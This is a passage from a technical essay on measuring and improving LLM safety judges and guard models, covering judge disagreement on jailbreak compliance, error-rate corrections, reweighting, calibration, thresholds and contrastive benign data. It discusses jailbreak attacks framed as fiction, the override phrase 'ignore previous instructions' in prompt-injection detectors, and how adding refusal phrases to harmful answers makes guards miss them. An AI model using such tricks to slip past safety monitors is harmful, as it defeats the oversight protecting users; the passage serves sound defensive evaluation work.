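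| Judge | Compliance, Qwen | Compliance, Gemma | All non-refusals, Qwen | All non-refusals, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 61.4% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 54.8% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 32.6% |
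| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% | 34.3% |

The judges roughly agreed on how often the models failed to refuse, but their compliance rates for Qwen differed by a factor of 25. For Gemma the factor was 22, even excluding Llama 3.1 8B, which found no compliance. Llama 3.1 8B still agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Bin Safi used as the reference, on 78.0% of Gemma's replies. Most of those replies were refusals, which are easy to label. Of the 128 replies that Gemini labelled as compliance, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 96 as evasions and 32 as refusals.

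The presentation of the answers seems to have misled the small judges. Many of the attacks ask for harmful content inside a story or a historical account, and the definition of evasion mentions fiction and educational overviews. Gemini labelled 26 of Qwen's replies to the attacks framed as fiction as compliant. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B gave that label to none of the 26, and gpt-oss-20b gave it to all of them. Size alone does not explain the difference, since gpt-oss-20b reported slightly more compliance than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Reasoning before answering may help, but Bin Safi did not test this by changing the judges' instructions.

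There were no definitive labels to check the judges against, but human annotators reviewed a small sample of replies. Their labels, weighted to represent all the replies, gave compliance rates of 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma, while Gemini's labels on the same sample gave 16.5% and 14.9%. The sample is too small to rank the better judges, but it suggests that the small judges' figures are far too low. The annotators also disagreed with Gemini on more than half of the replies it had labeled as evasions, so evasions are hard for both people and models to classify.

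The judges in Bin Safi's study were general models following instructions, not classifiers trained for safety, so their mistakes are not evidence of a selection effect in red-team data. The study also didn't test a scheme with only two labels. It does show a problem with the opposite simplification, which counts every non-refusal as a success. Some replies gave protective advice instead of the help requested, such as how to keep card details safe when the user asked for help stealing them. Classing these replies as evasions instead of refusals raised the non-refusal rate for Qwen, as judged by Claude Opus 5, by 8.9 points, although none of the added replies were harmful.

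The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot fix a judge's estimate of zero. Measured against Gemini's labels, Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 5.3% and a false positive rate of 0.1% on Qwen's replies. Using these figures to correct its estimate of zero for Gemma gives a compliance rate of −2.6%, whereas Gemini found 14.2%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar failure in a judge evaluating customer-service software that carries out transactions. The judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, so the corrected estimate could not rise above zero.

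Bin Safi recommends publishing how often the judge used each label, which is free. A judge that finds 330 evasions and 9 cases of compliance has probably mislabelled some replies, so someone should read the evasions. The counts also reveal when a judge uses a label far less often than other judges grading the same replies. Without the three small judges, the highest compliance rate was 2.0 times the lowest for Qwen and 2.7 times for Gemma.

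### When a model looks less safe, and when it looks safer

The reported rate is too high when false alarms outnumber missed harmful replies, and too low when misses outnumber false alarms. The two are equal when the true rate is

*a* = *f* / (*f* + 1 − *r*).

Lee and colleagues derive the equivalent threshold for judges of correct answers. The evaluator in the worked example, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 20%, has a threshold of 80%, so it would make any model with a true rate below that look less safe than it is. Llama 3.1 8B has a threshold of about 0.14% on Qwen's replies, so it would make almost any model look safer than it is.

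An evaluator that treats engagement with a request as a sign of harm has a higher false positive rate, which makes models look less safe. The effect is largest for models that rarely do harm and often answer carefully, because most of their replies are harmless and many engage with the request. Recall falls when the evaluator treats refusal wording as a sign of safety, and this makes models look safer. That effect matters most when a model often attaches disclaimers to harmful answers.

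Low recall changes the reported rate of harm by fewer percentage points than false positives do. If 5% of replies are harmful, missing all of them lowers the reported rate by 5 points, while a false positive rate of 20% raises it by 19. But low recall has worse consequences. A developer who overestimates harm may train a model to refuse too much, while one who underestimates it may release a model whose safeguards do not work.

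Rankings are more robust than the rates themselves, as long as the error rates are the same for every model. The formula can be rewritten as

reported rate = *f* + (*r* − *f*)*a*,

which always rises with *a* if recall exceeds the false positive rate. The evaluator then shrinks the differences between models but keeps them in the right order. A ranking can change only if the error rates differ between the models or attacks in the comparison.

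Differences in how models phrase refusals can distort comparisons of their safety. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, WildGuard caught 67.4% of harmful replies, but only 29.7% after they added a refusal phrase. Suppose two models give harmful answers to 10% of attacks, and one of them starts each harmful answer with such a phrase. At those detection rates, and leaving false alarms aside, WildGuard would report 6.7% for the plain model and 3.0% for the other. If the model with the phrase gave harmful answers twice as often, to 20% of attacks, WildGuard would report 5.9%, still slightly better than the plain model's score.

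## Reweighting and recalibration

When an evaluator misjudges ordinary traffic, its developer can change how scores turn into verdicts, or change how much each training example counts. Both methods take little work because they reuse existing data. They work best when only the base rate differs between training and use. They help less with kinds of exchange that are scarce in the training data, and don't help at all with kinds that are missing from it.

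### Thresholds and class balancing

Raising an evaluator's threshold for flagging lowers both recall and the false positive rate. Neither this nor the odds correction for a changed base rate alters the ranking of the replies, so both help only if the ranking is already good. They would not fix the rule "engaged means harmful", which gives every engaged reply the same score, so any threshold flags all of them or none.

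Class balancing weights examples during training so that the harmful and harmless classes have equal total weight. This keeps the classifier from neglecting the smaller class, but it also sets the base rate it learns to 50%. In the worked example's red-team set, with 360 harmful replies and 640 harmless ones, each harmful reply would get a weight of 1.39 and each harmless reply 0.78. A classifier with engagement as its only input would give engaged replies a 94% probability of harm instead of 90%. The true figure in ordinary use was 0.37%, so balancing makes the error slightly worse.

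### Weighting by density ratio

Importance weighting is more ambitious. It gives each training example the weight

*w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is how common the features *x* are in the training data and *q*(*x*) is how common they are in the population of interest. As Byrd and Lipton (2018) explain in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, a weighted average over the training data then gives an unbiased estimate of the average over the population. The developer doesn't know the ratio, but can estimate it:

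1. Collect an unlabelled sample of real traffic, the same size as the training set.
2. Train a second classifier to tell the two collections apart. Its odds that an exchange came from real traffic are an estimate of *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*).
3. Multiply each training example's loss by its estimated ratio, and train the evaluator on the weighted losses.

If a kind of exchange is three times as common in traffic as in the training data, each example of it gets a weight of 3. Unlike the base-rate correction, this weighting can correct for a dataset in which most harmless replies are refusals, provided the dataset also contains some ordinary answers.

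The second step works badly when the two collections are easy to tell apart, as the datasets Fomin pooled were. If the second classifier gave a handful of unusual attacks even odds and the rest odds of 1 to 999, that handful would dominate the training.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper is the standard reference for the method. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) reports that Shimodaira also proved that ordinary unweighted training is the best choice if the model can represent the true relationship between features and labels and there is enough data. Weights mainly help a model that is too simple to be right everywhere, because they determine where it makes its mistakes. This fits Zadrozny's finding that logistic regression worked well with a skewed sample.

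### When benign examples are few

Suppose the developer in the worked example adds 50 benign exchanges to the 1,000 attacks. These 50 must represent 99,000 benign exchanges in ordinary use, so each gets a weight of 1,980, while each attack keeps a weight of 1. If the model answered all 50, weighting lowers the overall share of engaged replies that are harmful from 80% to 0.36%, as it should.

But nearly everything the classifier learns about ordinary use now comes from 50 conversations. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size,

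(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Here the weights add up to 100,000 and their squares to 196,021,000, so the effective sample size is about 51. Although the dataset has 1,050 examples, its estimates of averages over ordinary use are about as precise as those from 51 exchanges drawn at random.

With only 50 random benign exchanges, wrongly labelling one as harmful would raise the apparent base rate from 0.36% to 2.3%. A classifier that flagged none of the 50 could still have a false positive rate of up to 5.8% (the upper 95% confidence bound), which would mean nearly 5,800 false alarms in 99,000 benign exchanges. The sample may also miss whole categories. The model needlessly refuses about 1% of benign prompts, so there is a 60% chance that the sample includes no such refusal.

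Collecting more benign exchanges would fix this problem, which better weights can't do. With 1,000 benign exchanges, each would need a weight of only 99, and the effective sample size would be about 1,020. Reweighting can't help when the dataset has no benign exchanges, as in the original red-team set.

### Why weights can fade in large networks

Even with enough examples, weights may have little effect on a large neural network. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. The same thing happened when they trained BERT to recognise paraphrases.

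The explanation lies in the loss function. Let *m* be the margin, the log-odds a network gives to the correct label. For an example the network already classifies correctly with confidence, cross-entropy (measured with natural logarithms) is roughly e^(−*m*). Multiplying by a weight *w* gives

*w* e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − ln *w*)).

A weight of 1,980 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 7.6. That reduction is large when margins are around 5 but trivial when they are in the hundreds. A network that classifies every training example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its outputs, so the margins keep growing and the weights matter less.

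*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows theoretically that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, training ends at the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side, however the examples are weighted. Wang and colleagues explain that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies in the same place don't move that boundary.

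Large networks can also fit the rare examples while still relying on a shortcut. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. They weighted the groups equally. In testing, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst-served group and the largest networks misclassified more than 60%, although the largest had made no errors in training.

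Their explanation is that a network with spare capacity tends to learn solutions that require it to memorise few examples. If it relies on a shortcut, it has to memorise only the exceptions. If it relies on a genuine but noisier signal, it has to memorise every example on which that signal is wrong, and a big dataset may contain more of these than there are exceptions to the shortcut. Among WildGuardMix's replies to harmful prompts, 2,294 are engaged but harmless, about 11% of the total. A large guard model trained on these replies could memorise those exceptions and keep the rule "engaged means harmful".

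Discarding data worked better than weighting it. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, a large network's error on the worst-served group fell to 15.1%, with only 3.4% of the training data. Byrd and Lipton also found that subsampling affected a network's predictions when weighting did not. For the WildGuardMix replies, cutting the three non-empty groups to equal size would leave 6,882 of 21,286. That loss is tolerable, but doing the same where there are only 50 benign exchanges would discard nearly all the attacks.

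Wang and colleagues blame the loss function, not the size of the network. They propose a loss that falls more slowly for large margins, for example as 1/*m*. A weighted loss of *w*/*m* equals an unweighted loss at a margin of *m*/*w*, so a weight of 1,980 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 1,980, however large the margin becomes. In their image experiments, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 points of test accuracy. Their theory covers only linear classifiers, and they did not test language models.

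In practice, developers rarely train long enough for the effect of the weights to fade. BERT needed over 100 passes through the training data for the effect of extreme weights to settle, while developers usually stop after three or four. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also cites theoretical findings that weights can still matter when training stops after a finite number of steps. Guard models are usually fine-tuned language models, so fading is probably a smaller problem for them than for the image networks. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, also preserved some of the effect, but dropout, another common way to limit overfitting, did not. They object that the effect of the weights then depends on the size of the penalty or the length of training, and nobody has a principled way to choose either for this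 purpose.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Fixed weights require the developer to decide in advance how much each kind of example should count. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training instead. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups by label and suspected shortcut. For a safety evaluator, the groups could be harmful and harmless replies, each split into refusals and engaged replies. The method then looks for the model with the smallest worst-group loss:

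minimise, over models, the maximum over groups of the average loss in the group.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each training example, it raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. Groups on which the model does badly therefore gain influence until it improves on them. The developer has to know each training example's group, but this information isn't needed to use the finished model.

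The table shows the lowest accuracy for any group in each of three datasets. Waterbirds pairs birds with misleading backgrounds, CelebA is the celebrity dataset, and MultiNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence contradicts or follows from another.

| Dataset | Smallest training group | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
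| CelebA | 1,387 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

MultiNLI is the closest to the evaluator's problem. Words like "never" tend to appear with contradictions in its training data, much as refusal wording appears with harmlessness labels in a guard model's. On MultiNLI, fixed weights slightly lowered accuracy on the worst group, even though the researchers used that accuracy to choose when to stop training. Group DRO raised it by 11 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points.

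Effective sample size can understate how much reweighting helps. The smallest group in the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land, has only 56 photographs, but weighting them still raised accuracy by 24 points. A few dozen examples can evidently be enough to reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut when the model already has good features and the group is fairly uniform. Ordinary conversation is far more varied, so 50 benign exchanges would probably not help as much.

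Group DRO has the same weakness as weighting when a network fits its training data perfectly, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. With standard settings, it did no better than ordinary training on CelebA (both 41.1%), and it did better only with a strong L2 penalty or early stopping. It also can't help a group with no training examples. WildGuardMix labels no refusals of harmful prompts as harmful, so group DRO would have no loss to measure for harmful replies that contain a refusal.

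### Seven attempted fixes

Fomin tried weighting and several other remedies to improve the performance of malicious-prompt detectors on datasets held out of training. AUC for Llama 3.1 8B was 8.4 points lower on these datasets than in ordinary cross-validation.

| Fix | How it works | Change in held-out results (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Penalises features that reveal a prompt's dataset | +0.4 |
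| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions that best distinguish the datasets | −1.75 |
| Inverse-frequency weighting | Weights each prompt by 1/(size of its dataset) | −1.0 |
| Inverse-square-root weighting | Weights each prompt by 1/√(size of its dataset) | −0.5 |
| Category weighting | Balances the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
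| Removing shortcut features | Sets 22 suspect features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these methods came close to closing the gap. Fomin argues that they fail because they assume a classifier can separate the signs of a dataset from the signs of an attack, when the two partly overlap in the model's activations. The projection result supports this explanation but, as Fomin acknowledges, doesn't prove it. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on one dataset by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4, while removing random directions barely changed accuracy on average.

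The comparison with the 8.4-point gap is also rough, because the gap is in AUC while the changes appear to be in accuracy. The best result, +0.7, came from a different model, Gemma 3 27B, whose gap was 8.0 points. Class balancing had little chance to help because Fomin's standard classifier already used it. Fomin describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive, and found no setting for adversarial training that both raised overall accuracy and gave stable results across runs.

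The weighting results provide little evidence about importance weighting itself, because Fomin's weights made small datasets or rare kinds of attack count for more, without estimating how common each kind of prompt was in the held-out dataset. The seven fixes also did not include group DRO. The classifiers were simple probes on a frozen model. Fine-tuning a whole guard model can change the features themselves, so these remedies might work better or worse there.

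### Whether guard scores mean what they say

A developer who sets a threshold of 80% might expect four in five replies scored at 80% to be harmful. A score with this property is calibrated. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its bin.

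Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared four guard models with six small general models on about 200 items from each of several public benchmarks.

| Model | False positive rate | Harmful items missed | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
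| Average of six general models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident, especially under jailbreak attacks. Llama Guard 3's confidence was off by about 15 points on average. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each had trained on data that overlapped one of the benchmarks. The guards' reliability also varied with the model that had written the replies, so a guard calibrated on one chatbot's output may need recalibrating for another's.

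Temperature scaling is the standard remedy. It divides the log-odds of every score by one number, the temperature, chosen to fit a labelled sample. Hu's best temperature for Qwen2.5 32B was 5.9, which turns a score of 99% into 69%. Temperature scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 across the six general models, but Hu did not try it on the guards. The method never changes the ranking of scores, and it changes no verdicts at a threshold of 50%.

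A single temperature can't correct a bias against one kind of reply. If an evaluator scores harmless engaged replies too high and harmful replies with refusal wording too low, the errors can cancel in an overall calibration figure. An average can also hide a large difference between harmful and harmless items. Hu reports that Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything.

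Half of Hu's items are harmful, so scores calibrated on them would be far too high for ordinary traffic. The choice of model can change too. Hu calculates the expected cost per item as

(1 − *b*)*f* + *b*λ(1 − *r*),

where *b* is the base rate, *f* the false positive rate, *r* the recall, and λ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With the rates in the table and a base rate of 50%, WildGuard is cheaper than Llama Guard 3 as long as a miss costs at least 0.35 times as much as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, a miss would have to cost about 35 times as much.

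### Setting a threshold on real traffic

The most dependable correction for a guard that ranks replies reasonably well is to set its threshold on the traffic it will filter:

1. Draw exchanges at random from recent traffic and have people label them.
2. Put the harmful ones aside and sort the rest by the guard's score.
3. Choose an acceptable false positive rate and set the threshold at the score that only this share of harmless exchanges exceeds.
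4. Check the rate on a second random sample, and measure recall separately on each kind of attack.

The acceptable false positive rate has to be low because harm is rare. In the worked example, a rate of 1% would produce 996 false alarms per 100,000 exchanges, compared with at most 360 correct flags. A rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms.

Tehabsim and colleagues show that the third step can greatly reduce detection. With a threshold set on curated prompts, the jailbreak detector MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama 2 (averaged over 12 types), but wrongly flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real users. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts lowered the false alarm rate to 5.4%, but also lowered detection to 57.0%. Much of the original detection depended on a threshold too low for ordinary use.

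The average detection rates also hide how much detection varies with the type of attack and the false positive rate allowed. On Llama 3, the reset detector caught 0.2% of attacks that add an optimised string of characters to a template. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of the same type, but would have caught all of them at a false positive rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4%.

The sample has to be large. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound that makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the developer sets the threshold for a false positive rate *q* on *m* independent harmless examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is no more than

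*q* + √(ln(2/δ) / 2*m*).

For a target of 5% and 95% confidence, this bound guarantees a rate below 14.6% with 200 examples, 9.3% with 1,000 and 6.4% with 10,000. The bound is conservative, and sharper methods give better guarantees from the same data. But for a target of 0.1%, the threshold depends on the one or two highest-scoring harmless examples, even when there are 1,000 of them.

Trying many thresholds on one sample and keeping the best creates another selection effect, because the best result may be due to luck. To address this, *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, fixes the candidate thresholds before looking at any labels and calculates error bounds that hold for all of them at once. If no candidate meets the target, the procedure certifies none. The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same population as the sample, so it no longer holds when users'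 behaviour changes.

Random samples measure recall poorly because 10,000 exchanges at the example's base rate would contain only about 36 harmful replies. If the guard caught 30 of them, its true recall could be from about 68% to 92%. Red-team data are much better, but they measure recall only on the attacks the red team tried.

Developers can also label high-scoring exchanges at a higher rate and correct for this with weights. If they label the 2,000 highest-scoring exchanges out of 100,000, and 2,000 chosen at random from the other 98,000, each exchange in the random group counts 49 times. Weighting is more reliable here than in training on red-team data, because the developers know every exchange's chance of selection and none is zero. But one harmful reply among the low scorers would still count as 49, so estimates of what the guard misses remain noisy.

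Retraining a guard changes its scores, so an old threshold may no longer give the intended false positive rate. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) converts scores so that each value corresponds to a fixed false positive rate, whichever version of the model produced it. In one test, the relative error between the actual and target rates was at most 2.3% for targets from 0.1% to 10%. The approach relies on benign traffic changing more slowly than attacks do, which Berlin takes to be typical of security work. It doesn't need an estimate of the base rate or examples of future attacks, but it does need a lot of benign traffic, which outside researchers seldom have.

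## Contrastive benign data

Reweighting existing examples can't add kinds of exchange that are missing from the training data, so developers also add new examples. Contrastive benign data are harmless examples that share the features a classifier might mistake for signs of harm. When a feature is common in both harmful and harmless examples, relying on it does little to reduce the training loss compared with relying on features that distinguish the two.

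Anthropic's 2025 summary of its Constitutional Classifiers contrasts recipes for mustard with recipes for mustard gas. A developer could write these as two prompts of the same form, "How do I make mustard?" and "How do I make mustard gas?" Neither the question form nor the word "mustard" would then predict the label.

Replies can form pairs too. For example, a user might ask how to get into a former partner's email account. Two replies might describe how account recovery works, but one then explains how to take over the account, while the other suggests how to ask the partner for the shared photographs the user wants back. Both engage with the request, but only the first is harmful, so a rule that judges replies by whether they engage will misclassify one of them.

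Based on WildGuardMix's counts, adding 6,047 harmless engaged replies to harmful prompts would make such replies as common as harmful ones. A classifier that used only engagement would then reduce its loss by about 31% instead of 61%. The remaining reduction comes from the refusals, which are all harmless, and more benign data can't change that.

### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

The method is older than chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied a toxicity classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man", because words like "gay" appeared disproportionately often in the toxic comments.

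The researchers added passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, assuming that encyclopaedia text is rarely toxic. They added enough that each word was no longer unusually common in toxic comments of a given length. The retrained classifier treated different identity terms more evenly, with little change in overall performance. Adding the same amount of randomly chosen Wikipedia text helped less, which suggests that the matching vocabulary mattered, not just the extra harmless text.

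### Attack-like prompts in WildGuardMix

Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write two kinds of harmless prompt for WildGuardMix. Some look like dangerous requests and follow ten categories from the XSTest benchmark, including words with two meanings, figurative language and harmless targets. Others discuss sensitive topics safely. The researchers then rewrote both harmful and harmless prompts, using two to seven jailbreak tactics for each.

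The resulting jailbreak-style prompts are almost evenly split, with 15,778 harmful and 15,750 harmless, so the presence of a jailbreak tactic is nearly useless for predicting the label. The direct synthetic prompts are less balanced, with 16,513 harmful and 6,017 harmless. Prompts from older datasets only partly offset this imbalance, adding 7,361 harmless and 2,130 harmful.

For about 17,800 of the synthetic prompts, the researchers also collected a refusal and a compliant answer. Both replies to a harmless prompt should be harmless, so whether a reply complies doesn't predict whether it is harmful. Compliant answers to harmful prompts are usually harmful, which is why there are few harmless replies that engage with harmful prompts. GPT-4 wrote a further 1,167 refusals and 1,167 compliant replies of kinds that an early version of the classifier had mislabelled, mostly answers with caveats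 or warnings. These can help a guard recognise that an answer with a caveat is still compliant, but most of them reply to harmless prompts, so they include few examples of harmful answers with caveats.

In ablations, Rao and colleagues retrained the guard without parts of the data, and they report that every component was critical to the guard's success. This is weak evidence that the contrastive prompts in particular matter, because the synthetic components mix harmful and harmless prompts, and removing a component removes both.

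Later tests suggest that the benefit is real but narrow. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) compared 13 guard models, and WildGuard had the highest F1 on XSTest, at 94.6. But it wrongly flagged 23.0% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, a set of automatically generated requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. The mosquito example would fit XSTest's category of harmless targets, so a failure to foresee this type of confusion can't fully explain the errors. WildGuard may have learned XSTest's typical wording better than the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

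Contrastive prompts also do little to improve the labels on replies. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 harmless replies with a harmless prompt and then a harmful one, and had guards classify the reply each time. The classification should have been the same both times, but the share of replies flagged was higher with the harmful prompt, by 30.8 percentage points for WildGuard and 42.4 for Qwen3Guard. This is close to a direct test of whether guards flag harmless replies that engage with harmful prompts. However, the paper does not separate refusals from replies that engage, and a reply written for one prompt may fit the other badly.

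### Safe replies in Aegis 2.0

NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset initially had the opposite shortage, too few refusals. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, had generated replies with Mistral 7B, an early open model that complied with many harmful requests. They then instructed a second model, Gemma 2 27B, to write 5,200 replies that avoided doing what the user asked. These make up 30% of the dataset's 17,368 exchanges.

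The instructions listed several strategies: refusing outright, offering a different kind of help, explaining the likely consequences, giving educational information, and steering the conversation somewhere safer. All but outright refusal can produce a reply with some substance. Ghosh and colleagues call all of these "synthetic refusals" and do not report how many replies used each strategy, so the share that engages with the request is unknown.

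They report that adding these replies substantially improved the guard's performance. Since the earlier data had so few refusals, plain refusals alone might have produced much of that gain. The variety of the replies may still have helped, and could help explain the two Nemotron guards' resistance to refusal phrases in Feng and colleagues' tests.

NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which uses the Aegis 2.0 method, also did well in the test with 250 matched replies, where its flag rate rose by only 0.4 points. But Lek and colleagues attribute this to NemoGuard's separate instructions for grading prompts and replies. ShieldGemma also has separate instructions, and its flag rate did not change.

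### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

The clearest experiment on contrastive benign data concerns prompt injection. Injections often include a phrase like "ignore previous instructions", and detectors can learn to flag the word "ignore" wherever it appears, even when a programmer asks how to ignore a warning. Li and Liu (2024) built a test for this error, NotInject, in *InjecGuard*. They listed words that were much more common in injections than in ordinary prompts and refined the list with help from three people with security expertise. GPT-4o mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three of these words.

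Four open detectors wrongly flagged many of the prompts. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 99%, detectors from Deepset and Fmops flagged 94% to 95%, and one from ProtectAI flagged 43%.

Li and Liu's remedy finds the trigger words automatically:

1. Train a detector in the ordinary way.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flags reveals a bias.
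3. Have GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless prompts that contain random combinations of the flagged tokens.
4. Add these prompts to the training data and train a new detector from scratch.

The table shows the accuracy of four versions. The format examples are injections that GPT-4o mini wrote in 17 formats, such as emails, spreadsheets and web pages, because attacks in some of these formats were rare in the original data.

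| Training data | Harmless prompts with trigger words | Other harmless prompts | Injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| Basic data and format examples | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Basic data and contrastive prompts | 89.4% | 84.7% | 71.6% |
| All three | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Adding the contrastive prompts to data that already included the format examples cut false alarms on NotInject from 121 to 43, and the detector also caught slightly more attacks. The prompts made up only about 1.3% of the training data. A regularisation method, which changes the training loss to discourage shortcuts, reduced false alarms almost as much but lowered accuracy on injections from 76.0% to 65.5%.

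Adding 435 format examples to a set of over 75,000 prompts had the opposite effect, raising false alarms on NotInject from 84 to 121. Li and Liu don't investigate why, but adding only attacks could easily strengthen a shortcut.

Fine-tuning the existing detector with the contrastive prompts produced only 68.1% accuracy on NotInject, compared with 87.3% after training from scratch. A developer who discovers a shortcut late may therefore need to do more than fine-tune the detector.

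The main weakness is that GPT-4o mini wrote both the contrastive prompts and NotInject, using much the same procedure, so some of the improvement could come from Li and Liu's detector learning that model's style. The detector also improved on harmless prompts from other sources, though by less, which suggests that style was not the only cause. The detector, later renamed PIGuard, also did well in the BELLS-O tests.

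### NotInject scores in 2026

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues published NotInject results for guards designed to detect harm, not injections. They also tested their own model, LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" account for a text. The table gives false positive rates on NotInject and PHTest. The PHTest rate is a range if they tested several sizes of a guard on it.

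| Guard | NotInject, one trigger word | NotInject, three trigger words | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 10.6% | 26.7–72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.5% | 19.8–31.9% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 2.7% | 23.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 1.8% | 19.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 12.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 2.0–10.2% |

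The low rates on NotInject are unsurprising, because words like "ignore" have no particular link with violence or hate. Each column covers only 113 prompts, so the difference between 0.9% and 2.7% is two prompts. PHTest is more relevant to these guards, and the same models make many more mistakes on it.

A model can also have a low false positive rate because it flags too little. The largest ShieldGemma had the lowest false positive rate on PHTest but an average F1 of only 35.7 on six other benchmarks. LLaDA-Guard is more informative because it had the highest average F1 and about half WildGuard's false positive rate on PHTest. It was trained on a mixture of WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, and either the mixture or the different training method could explain its advantage over WildGuard.

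### Probes and shared vocabulary

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026), which appears in an ICML workshop listing, makes a similar case about probes that detect malicious intent. The probes' AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words from the prompts.

This shows heavy reliance on particular words, but the result is far worse than random guessing, so removing the words must have made malicious prompts look more harmless than the benign ones. The test probably measures some effect of the editing as well as the loss of the words.

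As a remedy, the paper proposes training the probe on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. In a pilot, this substantially improved results on pairs of the same kind. Tests on ordinary prompts would show whether the probe had learned something more general.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has used contrastive data on a larger scale to train classifiers that block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another that scores replies as the model writes them. The system's "constitution" consists of written rules about which content to block or allow.

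A model without safety training writes prompts for each category in the constitution, then writes both harmful and harmless replies to each prompt. Another model filters out accidental refusals. Further steps translate and paraphrase the examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. If the filter works, nearly all the synthetic replies, harmful and harmless, engage with the prompt, so engagement can't predict the label. The researchers also add a fixed pool of ordinary harmless material from outside contractors, not from customers' conversations.

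The version for chemical weapons has an especially broad list of harmless topics. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as the properties of household products, and unrelated subjects, such as gardening. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to make a fake ID, which count as harmless for this classifier. Without them, the classifier could learn to flag anything that sounds criminal.

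False refusals fell steeply between versions, as did the refusal rate in the successor that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes.

| System | What it blocks | Refusals on Anthropic's traffic |
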